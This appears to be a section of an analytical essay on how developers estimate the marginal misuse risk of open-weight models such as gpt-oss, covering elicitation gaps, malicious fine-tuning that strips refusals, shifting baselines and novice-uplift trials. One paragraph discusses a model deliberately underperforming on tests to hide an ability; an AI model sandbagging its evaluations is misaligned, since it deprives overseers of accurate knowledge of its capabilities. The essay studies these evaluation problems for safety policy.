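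Testers have sometimes underestimated a model's capability by far more than 14 points. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them in several. A tester with a threshold of 50% would have wrongly reported a margin of 45 points based on the first result.

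Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether better elicitation would reveal more. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that elicitation can always be improved further, so there is no clear point to stop. As a practical standard, it suggests putting in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would.

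That standard makes the problem easier. As Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, a tester concerned with misuse only has to consider what people can get the model to do. C is then the best score the assumed attacker could reach, and a tester who is better at elicitation than the attacker should have little or no gap. OpenAI had its own reinforcement learning software, its Deep Research training data and help from o3, so a small gap is plausible for the attacker it described. Fine-tuning should also cover many simpler attacks. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that fine-tuning attacks often worked at least as well as attacks that only changed the model's input.

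The tester's advantage over attackers is less certain when the weights are public. Developers of closed models can fine-tune them or study versions without safety training, while attackers usually can't. Publishing the weights gives attackers essentially the same access, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, so the developer's only remaining advantages are better methods and data.

The developer is also only one of many teams that could fine-tune the model. If OpenAI and nine outside groups were equally good at worst-case fine-tuning and worked independently, OpenAI would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the best result. The best outside group might be ahead by only a point or two, but if it published its fine-tuned model, everyone else could use it. A developer therefore has to be clearly better than its likely attackers or leave a wide margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation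 Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends leaving wide margins and treating test results as lower bounds.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Mahran (2026) argues formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no test of behaviour alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Such hiding matters less for misuse than for dangers from AI systems that act on their own, because a model that hides a skill from its testers would probably hide it from an attacker too.

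### One skilled group can supply many users

People who misuse a model don't have to retrain it themselves, because they can use a version that someone else has made. Meta's assumption that misusers are not experts in language models is therefore not a good reason to leave out fine-tuning. For example, Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. Presumably most people who use those tools did not train them.

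Even if the necessary skill is rare, it may not protect much. Suppose 100 groups in the world could make a dangerous version of a model, and each has a 2% chance of publishing one. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

These numbers are invented. The chance of publication is probably much lower for a model trained in dangerous biology than for one trained only to answer every request. Capability training takes more work, and fewer people have a harmless reason to do it. METR's biology start-up would have such a reason, though, and removing the model from a website later would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

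This objection weakens a test of the released model much more than a test that uses malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's scores describe what anyone would get from a version as capable as its own, whoever trained it, so the claim covers a novice who downloads such a version. The claim fails for that novice only if somebody publishes a considerably better version, or if the scores are a poor guide to how much the model would help.

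#### States and companies

OpenAI assumed an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch, so its claim does not cover a state with a large AI programme. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can match the resources and expertise of such a state, and note that its real abilities are classified.

Such a state may not need the model, however. A government that wants a biological weapon can employ trained scientists, and would gain little from a model with less expertise than theirs. Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for models that offer new abilities or large savings, including models below human level that can automate attacks on a large scale. This exception seems more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can run many copies of a mediocre agent at once.

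A company may have both a larger budget than OpenAI assumed and a good reason to start from gpt-oss, because using finished weights avoids the cost and difficulty of building a model. OpenAI's definition of the attacker therefore leaves a more serious gap for companies that share their models than for states that could build their own.

### Fine-tuning one model and not the others

For marginal risk, the relevant quantity is the difference between the worst version of the new model and the worst version of what is already available. Suppose the new model scores n as released and fine-tuning adds g points, while the best existing model scores r and fine-tuning would add h points. The true difference is (n + g) − (r + h). What a developer measures depends on which models it fine-tunes:

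| Models fine-tuned | Measured difference | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (n + g) − (r + h) | None from this cause |
| New model only | (n + g) − r | Too high by h |
| Neither | n − r | Too high if h is larger than g, too low if g is larger |

An attacker would discard a version that fine-tuning had made worse, so h should not be negative. Fine-tuning only the new model therefore tends to overstate the risk that model adds.

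The error may have been larger than gpt-oss's measured lead. Across OpenAI's four biology tests, the fully altered gpt-oss averaged less than two points above the best existing open model on each test. OpenAI had removed the model's refusals, then raised its average by more than six points by giving it a browser and training it on biology. If the same browser and training had added two points to each of the other models, gpt-oss's lead would have disappeared.

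This bias supports the argument for release, since the measured difference is small and the real one is probably even smaller. But the same measurements make the existing models look safer than they are, so OpenAI's scores are a better guide to what gpt-oss added than to how dangerous open models already were.

Meta did not fine-tune its Code World Model or the models it used for comparison. On Cybench, Code World Model solved 10 hacking challenges and gpt-oss solved 11. If fine-tuning had let Code World Model solve three more challenges and gpt-oss only one more, their order would have reversed. If gpt-oss had improved more than Code World Model, Meta's model would have looked safer by comparison.

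Thinking Machines removed refusals from its Inkling models but doesn't say whether it did the same to the models it compared them with. If it didn't, the comparison probably overstates the risk Inkling added. Otherwise, the remaining error would depend on how each model responded to capability training, which the company doesn't describe.

### How small increases add up

Small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each developer estimates its marginal risk accurately. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test and a score of 60 would be dangerous. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring four points higher than the previous best. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added little risk, but the fifth model scores 60.

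The developers might not detect these steps, because four points on a 52-question test such as TroubleshootingBench is about two questions. Each developer could reasonably report that its model was within the margin of error of the previous one.

A new release can become part of the baseline for later models, as gpt-oss did. Within seven weeks of its release, Meta used it as a comparator in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. On the text-only virology questions, gpt-oss scored 40.7%, while the better of Meta's other two comparators scored 27.3%. A new model that scored 38% would have been almost 11 points above the baseline without gpt-oss, but almost three points below the baseline with it.

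Meta's Code World Model scored below all three on those questions, so it would have ranked last even without gpt-oss. On BioLP-Bench, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols, only gpt-oss scored higher than Code World Model. Without gpt-oss, Meta would have been releasing the highest-scoring model on that benchmark, though its lead over Llama was small enough to be due to chance.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this kind of gradual build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The brief is mainly about companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. At least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors, explicitly or implicitly.

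According to Williams and colleagues, a model reaches the critical threshold in Meta's framework only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two equally dangerous models are available, neither meets that definition, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. The worker would have become ill even without any one of the mines, but some courts would hold all five liable.

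Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the baseline fixed. In the example above, the fifth model is 20 points above the original baseline but only four above the latest one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons that include the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently say which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that absolute risk can rise unnoticed when baselines shift.

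OpenAI's High threshold for biology already works this way, with 2021 as its baseline. A developer that applied it properly would stop at the fifth model even if the fourth was already public. But the threshold only helps if the developer's tests can detect when a model has reached it.

### The case for judging marginal risk

Marginal risk is still worth considering, because withholding a model weaker than those people can already download prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits. Williams and colleagues regard marginal risk as a sensible measure in general. They also consider it easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure their absolute probability well.

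*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says marginal risk is usually the preferable measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. But it recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It also warns against including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline. If every company did so, each could justify behaving recklessly because it expected the others to.

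The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea altogether, calling it an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a poorly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. A second, independent laboratory like it would raise the monthly chance to almost 2%, adding almost as much risk as the first. The risks from open models don't add up in the same way if an attacker who already has one model gains little from another. The comparison fits accidents better, because harms such as bad medical advice increase with the number of people using unsafe models.

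According to Williams and colleagues, a second dangerous model adds no misuse risk only if attackers already know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

All three are doubtful for gpt-oss. OpenAI's name could attract people who had never heard of Kimi K2, and gpt-oss-120b runs on a single processor. It was also better than the other open models at troubleshooting, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek did better on questions about biological threats. An attacker could benefit from using gpt-oss with one of the others, so gpt-oss may have added risk even though another model had a similar average score.

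In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) tries to estimate the absolute danger of releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt expects that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed with good safeguards. Most of these deaths would come from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so the 100,000 estimate requires a larger increase or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain.

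Greenblatt still thinks the benefits of publishing such models would probably outweigh the deaths, because outside researchers could use them to study how to keep more powerful AI systems under control. Readers less worried about losing control of AI might well reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

The estimate of 100,000 deaths covers all such open models together. If developers judged only marginal risk, almost none of them would have to account for those deaths, because the first model to reach the dangerous level might be only slightly better than the one before, and each later model would add little to the existing danger.

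### Why an estimate needs a date

What people can do with a published model can change even though its weights stay the same. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continual risk monitoring, treats risk as something that can change with data, computing power, methods and conditions of use. OpenAI's scores for gpt-oss reflect the methods and data it used in the summer of 2025.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changes in elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities, affected results on certain tasks for AI agents much more than changes of model version did. Casper and colleagues write that training a model on a few examples, or having it reason in repeated steps, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. They consider this hidden potential poorly understood in open models.

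The safety margin is therefore temporary. If new tools and data raised the score an attacker could get on ProtocolQA by five points a year, the 13.8-point margin would last about two years and nine months. At ten points a year, it would last less than 17 months. Both rates are invented, but a developer could estimate the real rate by repeating its worst-case training every year with the latest methods.

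Google DeepMind warns in a paper that a technique discovered later may reveal that a developer released a model without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI cannot withdraw gpt-oss, so such a discovery could only help to warn people who defend against misuse and inform decisions about later models.

Defences may also improve, and Thinking Machines points out that this could make a model that is too risky to publish today less risky later. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the danger from models that help amateurs, but not from models that can substantially help with advanced weapons research.

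Newer open models also make older ones less attractive to attackers. An outdated estimate for gpt-oss may therefore have few practical consequences, but it is weaker evidence that the model is still below High. The estimate was less than three months old when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. Anyone who wanted to use it for a similar release a year later would have much more reason to rerun the tests.

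### From test scores to harm

OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on what a model enables novices to do, but OpenAI's tests measure how well the model answers questions. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set, and attackers can try approaches the testers never considered.

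A more direct test would give one group of novices the model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have. Both groups would attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, and the difference in their success rates would measure the uplift. Wallace and colleagues report benchmark scores rather than a trial of this kind.

Such a trial has to be large if few people succeed. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed without the model and 6% with it. The researchers would need about 370 people in each group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This helps explain why developers rely on benchmarks, especially before a release.

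Benchmarks are most informative when a model fails at something an attack requires. Wallace and colleagues apply this reasoning to hacking, writing that success on their emulated networks would not guarantee a High rating, but that failure strongly suggests a model lacks skills it would need to attack by itself. The same reasoning supports their biology conclusion only if troubleshooting is a real obstacle for novices and novices can't get help with it elsewhere. Closed models already answer many troubleshooting questions, so a novice could use those where gpt-oss was weak.

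High scores are harder to interpret. In June 2025, Greenblatt noted that o3 and several other models had beaten expert virologists on SecureBio's virology test, and that no transparent public test could rule out that they would substantially help with weapons. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, with good elicitation, was above the relevant danger threshold. If o3 was above it, OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss scored below o3 would be much less reassuring.

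In cybersecurity, too, harm depends on more than the model's ability. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) points out that finding the flaw was only one step in the attack, and that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

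In early October 2026, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had become an open model in April. Later in October, researchers and companies disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities, and there were more reports of hacks. Lambert still largely held this view but had become nervous about it and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert's best guess was that more people were now working to patch software. How fast they patch it affects how much damage an open model can do, and a developer cannot measure that speed by testing the model.
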